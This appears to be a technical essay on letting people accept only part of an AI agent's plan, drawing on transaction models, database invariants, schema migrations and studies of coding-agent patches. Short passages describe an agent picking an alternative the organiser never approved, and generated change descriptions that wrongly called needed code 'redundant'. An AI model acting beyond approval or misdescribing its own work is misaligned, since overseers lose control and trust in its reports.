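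For a small plan, a computer can find the repairs by testing every subset of the operations. With twenty operations, making a fresh copy of a large system for each subset would be too slow. It makes sense to start with the sets closest to the one the person accepted, since only 1,350 others differ from it in at most three operations. In the workshop, this search would find the first repair but miss the second, which differs in four. A designer should therefore also look for the largest safe set that adds nothing the person rejected.

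### Conditions attached to each step

Checking once, when the organiser approves the plan, is enough if the operations run immediately. But the organiser may approve a plan on Monday that runs on Friday, or one with steps that take days. Two older systems handled such delays by attaching conditions to individual steps.

The first is the ConTract model, which Wächter and Reuter developed at the University of Stuttgart. *ConTract* (Reuter, 2018) describes a ConTract as a script that orders the steps, such as calls to outside services, in a long-lived computation. A step can have an *entry invariant*, which must hold when it starts, and an *exit invariant*, which describes what it has established for later steps. For example, the condition that B has a booking could be the exit invariant of the step that books B and the entry invariant of the step that cancels A. If B has withdrawn the booking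 by Friday, the script doesn't cancel A.

Between the two steps, the system can either protect the condition or test it again. Rahm and Müller's lecture notes, *Das ConTract-Modell*, describe the locking as flexible because it uses conditions. The system could guarantee only that at least €6,000 stays available and let colleagues spend the rest, instead of freezing the entire budget for a week. After a failure, the system tries forward recovery first and compensates only if it can't continue.

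Bayou, a storage system from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, attached a check to every write. Researchers designed it in the 1990s for laptops that were often offline, so a user might reserve a meeting room without knowing that someone else had taken it. Each write had three parts:

- the change itself, such as a reservation for an hour at 1:30 pm;
- a *dependency check*, which is a query with its expected result, in this case a search for overlapping meetings that should find none; and
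- a *merge procedure*, a small program that runs if the result is different. In this example it tries 3:00 pm the same day and then 9:30 the next morning, and if both are taken it records the problem for a person to resolve.

The check can allow some changes. Suppose a user with $150 in an account transfers $100 from it. A system that rejected any change would cancel the transfer if the balance had fallen to $140, but a Bayou check can require only that the account still holds at least $100. Similarly, the organiser's approval of B could depend on the price being at most €6,000, rather than exactly €6,000.

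Merge procedures would suit agents well, as long as a person has approved the alternatives. For example, an organiser might accept venue B on Thursday or, failing that, on Friday. If the agent chose Friday on its own, the result could satisfy every invariant even though the organiser never agreed to it.

### Checking again at commit

*When AI Agents Commit* applies the same idea to agents whose information may be out of date by the time they act. In its main example, an agent orders stock after reading the inventory, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. Any of these can change before the order goes through, and the change may be hard to notice. For example, the issuer can revoke the certificate without the file changing, so the system has to check the certificate's current status as well as its contents.

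*When AI Agents Commit* defines two standards for the final check. The strict standard requires every value the agent used to be unchanged. The looser one accepts changes if the order still satisfies the current rules, and it tests all the current values together. Suppose a company has 20 units on order, with a cap of 100, and an agent proposes to order 50 more. If only the number on order changes, rising to 45, the new total is 95, which is within the cap. If only the cap changes, falling to 80, the total of 70 is still within it. But if both change, the total of 95 exceeds the cap of 80. Checking each new value separately against the old value of the other would miss this.

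In a simulation where changes affected 20% of transactions, 80.1% of transactions passed the strict standard and 92.8% passed the looser one. The agents reasoned for an average of 1.4 seconds. A person who reviews a plan after lunch leaves much more time for things to change, so a strict check could reject a large share of good plans.

The safety results are less reliable. The paper's version of the example uses an order of 60 units, and its tests count approval of that order as correct because 60 + 45 ≤ 80, but the sum is 105. The reported result that the prototype made no unjustified changes therefore can't be right as it stands. The error doesn't affect the argument for checking all the values together, but it shows how easily a mistake can get into the conditions or their tests.

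### Constraints on what a language model writes

Some invariants are hard to express in SQL, such as the requirement that an email to the attendees be accurate. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to declare such conditions for databases that use language models to process text. In its example, a language model extracts each patient's medical history from hospital records, summarises it, and identifies patients likely to have sepsis. The user can require the summary to agree with the original record, leave out test results and stay under 1,000 characters. The user can also require the reasoning behind each selection to be sound.

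If an output fails, the system retries up to a set number of times. If every retry fails, it keeps the faulty output, drops the affected record and anything that depends on it, or stops the whole query, depending on what the user chose. Dropping records amounts to automatic partial acceptance.

These constraints apply to a model's output, whereas an invariant of a plan applies to the state that results from the accepted operations. Suppose the agent's email correctly repeats the plan's venue, date and menu, so it would pass a check against the plan. If the organiser then rejects the booking of B but accepts the email, the email becomes false even though its text has not changed. To catch this, the system would have to compare the email with the state after partial acceptance.

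A language model could make that comparison and detect that the email promises lunch when the organiser has rejected the catering. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such checks make mistakes, unlike exact tests of length or format, and that measuring the error rate usually requires people to label examples. Their paper sets out a design and has no experiments. They also think that declaring a constraint is fairly easy, but that knowing which constraints a task needs is harder.

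### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A check can't catch problems that its invariants don't cover. If nobody had written that the latest email must match the calendar, the workshop check would allow 12 subsets instead of 6. In the six additional subsets, attendees would go to the wrong venue, either because the workshop moved without an email or because the email announced a move that never happened. The approval screen would still show that everything was in order, which may be worse than having no check if it makes the organiser less careful.

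Dependencies have the same weakness, but an agent can often suggest them by examining its own plan. The organiser, the agent or the developer of the tools has to think of the invariants more or less independently of the plan. A few general invariants, such as spending limits, will cover many plans. But one attendee's need for step-free access may apply only to this workshop, and the organiser may remember it only on seeing the new venue.

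Even a complete list doesn't help if the software lacks the information to test it. *When AI Agents Commit* proves a simple version of this. Suppose an operation is valid in one situation and invalid in another, but the checking software receives the same information in both. If the software ever approves the operation in the valid situation, it can also approve it in the invalid one. It can rule out this mistake only by never approving the operation in either. The paper also warns that its guarantees don't cover unrecorded dependencies, and that the system won't necessarily stop when a record is missing.

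### Effects that cannot run on a copy

The procedure starts by making a copy, which is easy for files and database tables but impossible for venue B. The software instead has to predict the effect of the booking from the tool's description or the venue's price list, so the check is only as accurate as the prediction. If the listed price of €6,000 leaves out 20% tax, the full plan passes at €10,300 but costs €11,500.

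For some operations, the agent can get better information before committing, for instance by asking B for a binding quotation. Prediction errors also matter less when the invariants are looser. A budget with €2,000 to spare, for example, would have covered the tax. The agent can also check the actual result after each external operation and stop before the next one. It would then have discovered the tax before cancelling A, when the organiser could still withdraw from B for €300.

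Even a correct prediction can be out of date a moment later. *When AI Agents Commit* therefore has outside services promise to keep a condition true until the commit is complete. In the workshop example, B would hold the room at the quoted price for this particular plan. If the connection fails and B can't tell whether the commit went through, it has to keep holding the room until it has proof either way. This protects the plan, but the room might stand empty on the day. A database can't force venues to accept these terms, and few are likely to agree to them.

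## The case for operations that are safe in any combination

Checking an accepted set requires either a copy of everything it changes or a good prediction of the result. A designer can avoid the check by building the plan from operations that don't rely on each other, so that the organiser can safely tick any combination of boxes.

### A proof by induction

An operation *preserves* the invariants if, whenever they all hold and the operation can run, they all still hold after it runs. If the starting state is coherent and every operation in a plan preserves the invariants, every accepted set whose operations can run is safe.

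To prove this, let the accepted operations a₁, …, aₘ lead from s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to sₘ.

- Every invariant holds in s₀, because the starting state is coherent.
- If every invariant holds in sₖ₋₁, then aₖ runs in a coherent state and preserves the invariants, so they all hold in sₖ.

By induction, they all hold in sₘ.

The proof doesn't depend on which operations were rejected, so it covers every subset. For a plan of twenty operations, a designer has to check twenty operations instead of more than a million subsets. The intermediate states are coherent too, so a crash or a long pause does no harm. If a rejection stops a later operation from running, the agent can skip it, since doing nothing keeps the state coherent. Databases rely on the same argument for whole transactions, as Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) explain in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended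 Version)*. If each transaction preserves correctness by itself, running them one after another does too.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a plan contains only the hire of the projector. Both of its subsets are safe, since the bill is either €5,000 or €5,800. But hiring the projector doesn't preserve the spending limit, because it would raise a €10,000 bill to €10,800, even though this plan never reaches a €10,000 bill. An exact condition would consider only the states that subsets of the earlier operations can produce, but there may be 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these before the last of n operations, so checking it would save little work compared with testing every subset.

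### Merging the first four operations

When an operation breaks an invariant, the designer can sometimes add a precondition that rules out the bad cases. For example, cancelling A could require that the calendar no longer lists A. But no useful precondition can fix the calendar change, because it always leaves the latest email out of date. The designer has to merge the calendar change with sending a new email, so that the two match again.

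Booking B and cancelling A also belong together, because the booking takes spending to €11,000 and the cancellation brings it back under the limit. If the organiser accepted only this pair, the calendar would name a venue without a booking, so the two pairs must also be merged. The result is a single operation, "move the workshop", with a net cost of €1,000. It resembles an atomic group, and the agent still needs staging or compensation to handle a failure halfway through.

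The catering is still unsafe by itself, because lunch would go to B while the workshop stayed at A. A precondition that B has a booking would turn this into a visible error. A better solution is to order lunch to whichever venue the calendar names when the operation runs. All eight combinations are then safe, assuming the caterer charges the same at both venues:

| Extras accepted | Stay at A | Move to B |
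|---|---|---|
| None | €5,000 | €6,000 |
| Projector | €5,800 | €6,800 |
| Lunch | €8,500 | €9,500 |
| Lunch and projector | €9,300 | €10,300 |

The redesign adds two sensible outcomes, lunch at A with or without the projector, to the six safe subsets of the original plan, but it requires the move to come before the lunch order. If an earlier plan had already ordered lunch to A, the move would also have to redirect it.

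The projector needs no redesign, but each of the three operations can break the spending limit from at least one valid state. The combinations are affordable because no operation now lowers the bill, whereas cancelling A used to. The full plan is therefore the most expensive choice, and the designer has to check only its total.

Merging operations takes away choices. For example, an organiser who would rather phone the attendees can't reject the email and keep the rest of the move. Programmers face the same trade-off when they group code changes. One large Git commit and several small ones can contain the same edits, but *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) notes that they behave differently when someone reverts only some of those edits.

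### Changes that can stop at any stage

Sometimes a designer can add intermediate steps instead of merging. Renaming a database column is a common case. If a developer does it in one step, any program that still uses the old name stops working. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) describes a slightly harder change, splitting a column of full names into separate columns for first and last names. The invariant is that every column a running program uses exists and contains correct values.

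| Stage | State if the work stops here |
|---|---|
| 1. Add the new columns, empty | Nothing uses them yet |
| 2. Write each new or changed name to both the old and new columns | Earlier records are blank in the new columns, but nothing reads those yet |
| 3. Copy the earlier names across | Old and new columns agree |
| 4. Switch the application to reading the new columns | The old column is still correct for other programs |
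| 5. Stop writing to the old column | The old column goes out of date, but nothing should be reading it |
| 6. Remove the old column | The change is complete and hard to reverse |

Every stopping point is safe if the developer has checked for anything else that uses the old column, such as reports and scheduled jobs. A reader also pointed out in a comment that new records will fail at stage 5, when the application stops supplying a value for the old column, if the database still requires one.

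Other orders cause trouble:

- Switching before copying shows blank names for existing users.
- Copying before the application writes to both places misses any name that changes in between.
- Removing the old column before the switch breaks the application.

Stopping after any stage is safe, but some combinations of stages are not. For example, a developer with a checkbox for each of the six stages could reject the copying and accept the switch. If each stage checks that the previous one is complete, the 64 possible choices reduce to the seven safe stopping points, including the one before any work begins.

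Google faced a harder version of this problem with F1, the database behind its advertising business. F1 ran on hundreds of servers that adopted a new database structure at different times. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) showed how adding an index in one step could corrupt the data. A server with the new structure adds a record and its index entry. Another server, still on the old structure, deletes the record but leaves the index entry, because the old structure doesn't include the index. A search of the index then finds an entry for a record that no longer exists.

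Rae and colleagues proved that adding or removing a table, column or index in one step always carries this kind of risk in F1, but that a safe sequence of smaller steps always exists. To add an index, for example, F1 first lets servers only delete its entries, then lets them write entries but not read them, then fills in the missing entries, and finally allows reads. The proof assumes that no server is more than one version behind. Developing the formal model also exposed two subtle bugs in the system Google was already using.

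Combining steps can itself cause failures. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, a guide for its developers, spreads the removal of a database column over three releases. The first makes the application ignore the column, the second removes the column, and the third deletes the instruction to ignore it. If one release did the first two steps, copies of the application that were already running could fail when they looked for the missing column. A reviewer who asked an agent to merge these steps for tidiness would make the change less safe.

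The workshop could use the same pattern with a larger budget. The agent would book B, then change the calendar and send the email as one operation, and finally cancel A. The calendar and email operation would require a booking at B, and the cancellation would require the calendar to show B. The organiser could stop after any of these steps. But they might pay for both venues, lunch and a projector, so the limit would have to be €15,300 instead of €10,500.

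### Merging with other people's changes

The induction result assumes that each operation runs in the current state. But an agent may work on a private copy while other people or agents change the original. *CoAgent* (2026) describes current multi-agent systems that give each agent its own copy and merge the copies at the end. Merging two coherent copies can produce an incoherent state.

Bailis and colleagues call the property that prevents this *invariant confluence*. Write D ⊔ E for the result of merging two states D and E. A set of transactions is invariant confluent for a given invariant if D ⊔ E satisfies the invariant whenever

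- D and E both come from the same valid state, through transactions in the set and merges; and
- every state along the way satisfies the invariant.

They prove that this is exactly what a database needs for its copies to accept transactions independently, stay valid, and eventually match.

The answer depends on the kind of change as well as the invariant. The table gives their results for some common rules.

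| Invariant | Change | Invariant confluent? |
|---|---|---|
| A field is never empty | Any | Yes |
| Identifiers are unique | The user chooses a specific one | No |
| Identifiers are unique | The database chooses one | Yes |
| Every reference points to an existing record | Add records | Yes |
| Every reference points to an existing record | Delete a record | No |
| Every reference points to an existing record | Delete a record and everything that refers to it | Yes |
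| A counter stays above a minimum | Increase it | Yes |
| A counter stays above a minimum | Decrease it | No |

One copy of a database might give Stan the identifier 5 while another gives it to Mary. This can't happen if each copy picks identifiers from its own range.

Many practical rules pass the test. Ten of the twelve invariants in TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier, are invariant confluent under its transactions. The other two require order numbers to be sequential. Bailis and colleagues built a prototype that coordinated only when assigning these numbers, and did so on a single server for each order. It processed 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, about 25 times the previous best result.

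Invariant confluence is useful when an accepted part of a plan is merged with changes that others have made, but it doesn't show that a person can safely reject part of a transaction. The earlier transaction adds 100 to both A and B, and the invariant is that A equals B. If merging adds up the increases from both copies, A and B stay equal however many times the transaction runs on each copy. But if someone accepts only the increase to A, the invariant breaks.

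The reverse can happen too. If a plan only spends money and the whole plan is affordable, any part of it is too. But suppose the organiser accepts the full workshop plan, which brings the bill to €10,300, while a colleague working from the original bill of €5,000 orders chairs for €400. Each change alone keeps the bill within the limit, but both together bring it to €10,700, which is over the limit.

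No program can test for invariant confluence in every case, but software can often do it. A simpler test is to check whether merging any two valid states gives a valid state. Whittaker and Hellerstein, in *Checking Invariant Confluence, In Whole or In Parts*, show by induction that passing this test is sufficient. Failing it doesn't rule out invariant confluence, because the failure may involve states that never occur, as with the projector. Their program, Lucy, therefore looks for a counterexample and asks the user whether those states can occur. It handled each of their examples in under half a second.

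### One check for every permitted combination

Software companies often build a family of programs, called a *product line*, from a set of optional features. Customers choose features much as the organiser chooses operations. A feature may refer to code that only another feature supplies, so some combinations won't compile. Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

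Thaker, Batory and colleagues, in *Safe Composition of Product Lines*, check all the permitted combinations together. In their smallest example, one optional feature, `addD`, defines a piece of code called D, and another, `refC`, uses it. The method has three steps:

1. Write the rules about which features customers may combine as a logical formula, P.
2. Find each requirement in the code, such as that `refC` needs `addD`.
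3. Ask a solver, a program that searches for ways to make a formula true, whether P can hold with `refC` present and `addD` absent.

Any such case the solver finds is a broken program, and a proof that none exists means every permitted combination meets that requirement.

Thaker and colleagues tested this on Prevayler, an open-source database program, which they had divided into seven features. The check took 8 seconds and covered 91 distinct requirements. It showed that the feature for copying a database depended on the one for saving snapshots, that the supposedly optional clock was essential, and that two pieces of code were in the wrong feature. Checking the larger product lines, with up to about 50,000 lines of code, took less than 30 seconds.

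None of these product lines allowed more than 80 programs, so testing every program would have been feasible, if slow. The method also checks only that the code a feature refers to exists, and Thaker and colleagues had not proved that their list of requirements was complete. Delaware, Cook and Batory later studied the problem with a formal model in *A Machine-Checked Model of Safe Composition*. *Type-Safe Feature-Oriented Product Lines* (2010) presents a type system that guarantees every valid combination is well typed.

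A solver can check an agent's plan in the same way before anyone sees it. For the original workshop plan, P would consist of the declared dependencies, and a solver that handles arithmetic would check whether any permitted set costs more than €10,500. It would find one that books B without cancelling A. After the designer added the missing dependency, the solver would prove that no permitted set exceeded that amount. The organiser could then choose any permitted set without another check, as long as the prices and the budget stayed the same.

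### Totals and reserved shares

A shared total is difficult because no single operation can keep it within a limit. Even after the redesign, the workshop's full bill leaves only €200 to spare, and a colleague's €400 order would exceed that. The remedy is *escrow*, which reserves part of the total for each operation in advance. The organiser has €5,500 left to spend and could reserve €1,000 for the move, €3,500 for lunch and €800 for the projector. Each operation then only has to stay within its own share, whichever operations the organiser accepts, and colleagues can spend the remaining €200. The induction result then applies to the budget.

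Databases use escrow to let separate copies draw on shares of the same total. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) presents a counter that uses such shares and reports that it was much faster than having the copies agree on every change. Dividing the total this way reduces flexibility. If the organiser rejects lunch and wants a €1,500 projector instead, there is enough money, but the projector's share is too small until someone reallocates it.

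Even when each agent has a reserved share of the budget, the agents can overspend if the system releases a share too early. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents that may each make one payment. One agent pays. The other sends its payment but gets no reply, so the system assumes the payment failed and gives its share to the first agent, which pays again. The second agent's payment then goes through, making three payments when the user authorised two. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until there is proof that the payment did or did not happen, or write it off permanently. Their prototype stayed within budget in tests with crashes, lost connections and repeated messages.

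Such caution would block the workshop plan, even though the final bill would be within the limit. Until A confirms the refund, the move could cost €6,000, which is €500 more than the organiser has left.

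## How often removing one part breaks the rest

The five views disagree partly about how many of an agent's operations need each other. If most do, people lose little by accepting plans as a whole, because they had few safe alternatives. If most operations are independent, people lose a lot, and the agent has only a few dependencies to declare. The best measurements come from code, because researchers can take one change out of a finished program, run the tests again and see what fails.

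### Removing one block at a time

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) did this with 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes) by 18 models. Of these, 6,728 solved tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from Python projects. The other 932 solved tasks in DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages.

Delta Residue Attribution splits each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. These are close to *hunks*, the contiguous blocks that coding tools usually let people accept or reject. The method restores the original lines of one block, leaves the rest of the patch in place and reruns the task's tests. If any test fails, the block counts as needed.

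On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in a patch were needed on SWE-bench Verified and 79.7% on DeepSWE. The figures for developers' own patches were similar, at 86.4% and 78.5%.

These averages overstate how much the code blocks in a patch depend on each other. More than half of the SWE-bench Verified patches have only one block, which counts as needed by definition. In patches with several blocks, an average of about 75% are needed. If every block counts equally, the share of needed blocks is 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 76% on DeepSWE (among blocks that the researchers could trace to a step of the agent's work). A programmer could therefore reject about one block in four without causing a test to fail.

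The share also depends on what the tests cover. On a third benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, about 60% of the code blocks from two models were needed, compared with about half of those from developers.

A block counts as needed if removing it makes a test fail, but the failure may mean only that the task is unfinished. The benchmark has new tests, which fail before the patch and pass after it, and old tests, which pass both before and after. The new tests check whether the problem is solved, so if removing a block makes only a new test fail, the original bug may still be there. If an old test fails, the program has lost something that worked both before and after the agent's patch, which is much closer to an incoherent state.

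Goel and colleagues do not report the two kinds of failure separately, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate. A program went through 6,724 of the patches and removed code blocks as long as the old tests still passed. It never removed a patch's last block.

- 2,943 of the patches had several code blocks, 11,410 in total.
- The program removed 4,047 of these and kept 7,363.
- The rule about last blocks can explain at most one kept block per patch, or 2,943.
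- A failing old test must therefore explain nearly all of the other 4,420, which is 39% of the 11,410.

Between about 39% and 65% of the attempted removals broke something that used to work. Because the program removed blocks cumulatively, this is not exactly the rate for a single rejection from an otherwise complete patch. Still, the results suggest that accepting part of a patch quite often leaves the code worse off than accepting all of it or none.

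Removing blocks one at a time also shows little about the effect of removing several together. If one block renames a function and another updates the only call to it, each counts as needed, but a programmer can safely reject both. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* describes a stricter standard from planning research that covers such cases. A plan is *perfectly justified* only if removing any group of operations would make it invalid.

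The opposite problem, in which a programmer can reject either of two blocks but not both, seems rare. Goel and colleagues identified 2,717 unneeded blocks with a stricter check that also compared the program's behaviour with the developer's version. When they removed all of these blocks at once, 6,710 of the 6,724 patches still passed.

### Applying a patch piece by piece

In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 100 Python projects. The median patch had 21 hunks in seven files. The researchers started from the original program and added the pieces of each patch one at a time, as separate Git commits. After each commit, they checked whether the program was *runnable*, meaning that the testing tool could find and load the tests.

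One of their examples shows how two harmless-looking edits can depend on each other. A program looks up its default storage backend in a dictionary. The patch makes three changes:

- A adjusts the logging level.
- B replaces the dictionary's `local` entry with `sqlite`.
- C changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`.

With B alone, the program looks for `local`, which is gone. With C alone, it looks for `sqlite`, which isn't there yet. Either way it crashes as it loads, so applying B and C one at a time fails in either order. A is independent of both, so four of the eight subsets are safe, namely those that include both B and C or neither. The transaction that adds 100 to two equal numbers has the same structure.

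Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the patches. Their system, RucTangle, uses an agent to group the changes by purpose and order the groups, then runs the check after each group. If a version fails, RucTangle first tries another order, then sends the error message to the agent for up to two rounds of revision, and finally merges neighbouring groups until the result runs.

| How the patch was divided | Average number of pieces | Patches where every version ran | Tests that temporarily failed |
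|---|---|---|---|
| One piece per hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| One piece per file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

The last column covers tests that pass on the finished program. It gives the average share that went from passing to failing at some point along the way.

RucTangle can always reach 100% by merging groups until the program runs, if necessary back into a single piece, though only 0.8% of the patches ended up that way. The drop in test failures is better evidence, because RucTangle never used the test results to choose its groups. Good grouping therefore seems to remove most of the breakage while leaving a person about eight pieces to choose from. However, RucTangle took an average of 276 seconds per patch, which is a long wait for an approval screen.

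These figures don't measure the chance that a person's selection will work. A patch with 21 hunks has 22 stopping points but about two million possible selections. The researchers also ordered the hunks to respect the dependencies they could detect, whereas a person may reject an early hunk and accept later ones that need it. For both reasons, arbitrary selections are probably riskier than the table suggests. But a patch in 30 pieces counts as a failure if even one of its versions doesn't run, so a programmer who stopped at a random point would face a risk below 37.4%.

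Some older tools deal with selections more directly. Jiang and colleagues mention Safe-commit, which finds subsets of a programmer's changes that cause no additional existing tests to fail, and Crisp, which uses selected changes to build versions of a program that compile.

Separating changes well can also make it easier to repair code after a failure. Jiang and colleagues used a framework called TangleEval to measure the benefit of grouping. They gave two models 453 agent-written patches that had made passing tests fail and asked them to repair the damage. When the models had RucTangle's history and a pointer to the Git commit that had probably caused the failure, their success rates rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and from 30.8% to 36.0%. Of four other models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse.

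The generated descriptions of the pieces were not always reliable. In one case, a patch deleted line breaks that the program needed, and the description called them "redundant". A repair agent found the deletion, but the description made it doubt the correct repair until it ran out of steps. A person who chooses which pieces to accept by their descriptions could be misled in the same way.

### Whether agents group changes as developers do

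RucTangle used error messages to correct its groups. *AtomicCommitBench*, from July 2026, tests how well agents group changes without such messages. Each of its 800 tasks combines two to eight consecutive Git commits by one developer into a single patch, and the agent must sort the hunks back into commits. The score measures agreement with the developer's grouping, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

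| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 |
| GLM-5 | 0.43 |
| One group per file | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 |

Two of the four models did worse than grouping by file, although all four are now old. A low score doesn't always mean a bad grouping, since developers can reasonably divide the same change in different ways. The groupings from GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 matched each other (0.59) more closely than either matched the developers' groupings.

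Files are a poor unit for accepting or rejecting changes because related changes often span several files. Of the Git commits, 59.5% touched more than one file, and in 35.4% of the tasks, at least one file contained hunks from different commits. The agents tended to group unrelated changes to the same file, and to attach tests and helper code to the nearest edit instead of the change they supported. Automatically generated hints about dependencies improved the two weaker models by 0.05 and 0.08 but did not improve the two stronger ones.

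When grouping hunks, Kimi K2.5 left out or duplicated some in 250 of the 800 tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so in only two. Software can easily detect these errors, so an approval screen should check for them before showing the groups.

*AtomicCommitBench* also includes an experiment that resembles rejecting one group from a finished plan. The researchers reversed one group at a time in the final code and reran the tests that the developer had changed. With GPT-5.4's groups, this broke about 4% of the tests on average. But reversing the entire patch broke only 9.4%, so a low figure is weak evidence that a removal is harmless. The sample was also selective, because it included only 151 tasks where the tests would run and at least one partial reversal made a test fail.

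Developers also often mix unrelated changes in a single commit. *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which 11% to 40% of Git commits were mixed in this way. It notes that a developer who reverts such a commit to remove an unwanted feature may also bring back a security flaw that the commit had fixed.

Links in the code don't reliably show which edits belong together. In one paper's example, a tool that follows the variable `pw` would group two edits that have different purposes. One corrects the variable's type, and the other replaces a call to the wrong function. The paper's system also asks language models to infer the purpose of each change, and it assigned 57% of the changed pieces of code correctly on average. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, an adapted version of this system produced fully runnable histories for 73.8% of the patches it could divide,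 barely more than splitting by file did.

Tracing code links alone would also miss some relationships. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) reports that two developers examined samples of 311 mixed Git commits in C# and 375 in Java. They found both explicit dependencies in the code's structure and implicit ones in 93% of the C# commits and 92% of the Java commits. An agent that declares dependencies for a patch therefore usually has to find both kinds.

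### How well tests work as invariants

If tests reliably caught bad combinations of hunks, a programmer could accept any hunks they liked and run the tests to check the result. Goel and colleagues tried something similar. They removed every block they could without failing the tests available to the agent, which were the project's old tests and the agent's own. They then ran the benchmark's tests, which the agent had not seen.

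After this pruning, 89.1% of 2,495 patches still solved the task. But 1,468 of them had only one code block, which the procedure wasn't allowed to remove, so all the failures were among the other 1,027. Only about 74% of those still solved the task. Most of the wrongly removed blocks implemented behaviour that neither set of tests covered.

This result is ambiguous for partial acceptance, because a removal that only leaves out part of the solution is not a failure of the check. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code from 271 tasks and counted how many each set of tests detected.

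| Tests | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Old tests in the files the agent had edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent had added or changed | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's tests | 77.1% |

The old tests missed more than half of the artificial bugs, which makes them a poor invariant, although an artificial bug is not the same as a rejected hunk. The agents' own tests did much better. But those tests are also operations in the plan, and a programmer who thinks a patch is too long may well reject them first. An approval tool could still run the rejected tests on its private copy without adding them to the project.

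Removing a block can also change what the program does even if every test passes, and passing tests don't show whether the change is harmful or an improvement. Goel and colleagues had a language model write extra checks for 3,559 blocks that could be removed without failing the benchmark's tests. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases. In 36%, the developer's version behaved like the full patch, so a programmer who rejected the block would lose behaviour the developer had wanted. In 45%, it behaved like the patch without the block, so rejecting the block would arguably be an improvement.

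The agents themselves were more careful about what to remove. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each code block and drop any they couldn't justify, the models dropped 9% of the blocks, and 98.2% of the rechecked patches still passed. The models found only about a third of the unneeded code, so they would list few parts as optional, but those parts would be fairly safe to leave out.

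### Bookings, messages and everyday tasks

Outside code, there seem to be no published measurements of how often rejecting one operation leaves an incoherent state. The available evidence mostly concerns whether operations can still run or whether the task still succeeds.

*Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (2025) covers four datasets of plans for tool-using agents. In three of them, the average plan has between one and two dependencies between tools. In the fourth, which covers everyday services, plans have almost none. These low counts suggest that the steps of plans outside code depend little on each other. However, the workshop plan's steps would also look independent by this measure, and most of its subsets are unsafe.

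In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent of Delta Residue Attribution. They took successful runs from simulators of household chores and online shopping, removed one step and any later steps that were impossible without it, and replayed the rest. If the task still succeeded, the step was redundant.

In one example, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The trip to the bathroom and the return are both redundant. But if the researchers remove only the return, the agent is still in the bathroom and never gets the clothes. As with the renamed function, the safe choice is to remove both. The simulators report only success or failure at the end, so these replays can't show whether a failed run left the task unfinished or the state incoherent.

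Lin and colleagues' experiment on linked notes comes closer to measuring how often removing one part breaks the rest, because it looked for correct notes that became wrong. But the experiment involved edits to text, and the researchers built the tasks around dependencies they already knew.

Researchers could probably measure directly how often removing one part of a plan breaks the rest, using simulated apps such as AppWorld that keep their data in a resettable database. They could take successful plans of up to about ten operations, replay every subset of those operations, and check each result against a list of invariants, which are conditions the data must always satisfy. A ten-operation plan has 1,024 subsets, and replaying them doesn't require running a language model again because the operations are already fixed. Most of the work would be writing the invariants.

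## How people choose what to accept, and what agents do next

Accepting a plan step by step works only if people choose well and the agent adapts to their choices. When operations depend on each other, someone has to choose a set that works together. The five views also differ on how well people can do this, and on whether the agent then continues from the state they chose or from the one it had planned.

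### What current tools let people do

In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, programmers can click "Keep" or "Undo" for a single change made by the Copilot agent, for a file or for everything at once. LangChain, a framework for building agents, instead pauses before a tool call so that a person can approve, edit or reject it. The table compares the two, based on their official guides, Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* and LangChain's *Human in the loop*.

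| | VS Code with Copilot | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the change happened before the review? | Yes, the edit is already on disk | No, the call waits for a decision |
| Does the person get a warning about dependent operations? | The guide describes none | The guide describes none |
| What does the agent learn from a rejection? | Undo leaves the conversation as it was, and the guide mentions no message | It receives a message with the person's feedback |

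Because the edits are on disk, the programmer can undo one, run the tests and see whether the rest still work together. Nobody can test an email this way, so a pause before sending suits emails better. But without a warning about dependencies between edits, the programmer has to rely on the tests or the editor's ordinary error messages to find mistakes.

Undoing every edit in VS Code's list can still reject only part of the agent's work, because the list leaves out changes the agent made through terminal commands or scripts. If the agent upgrades a library from the terminal and then adapts the program to it, undoing the listed edits restores the old program but leaves the new library in place.

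The changes a tool lets people accept or reject may also not match what they want to keep. In *Cursor Agent UI Improvement for cherry-picking applied code*, a forum request from the time of Claude 3.7, a user describes an agent that made a good edit and then, while responding to the same prompt, broke it with further edits to the same file. The user wanted to keep only the first edit but had to accept or reject them all.

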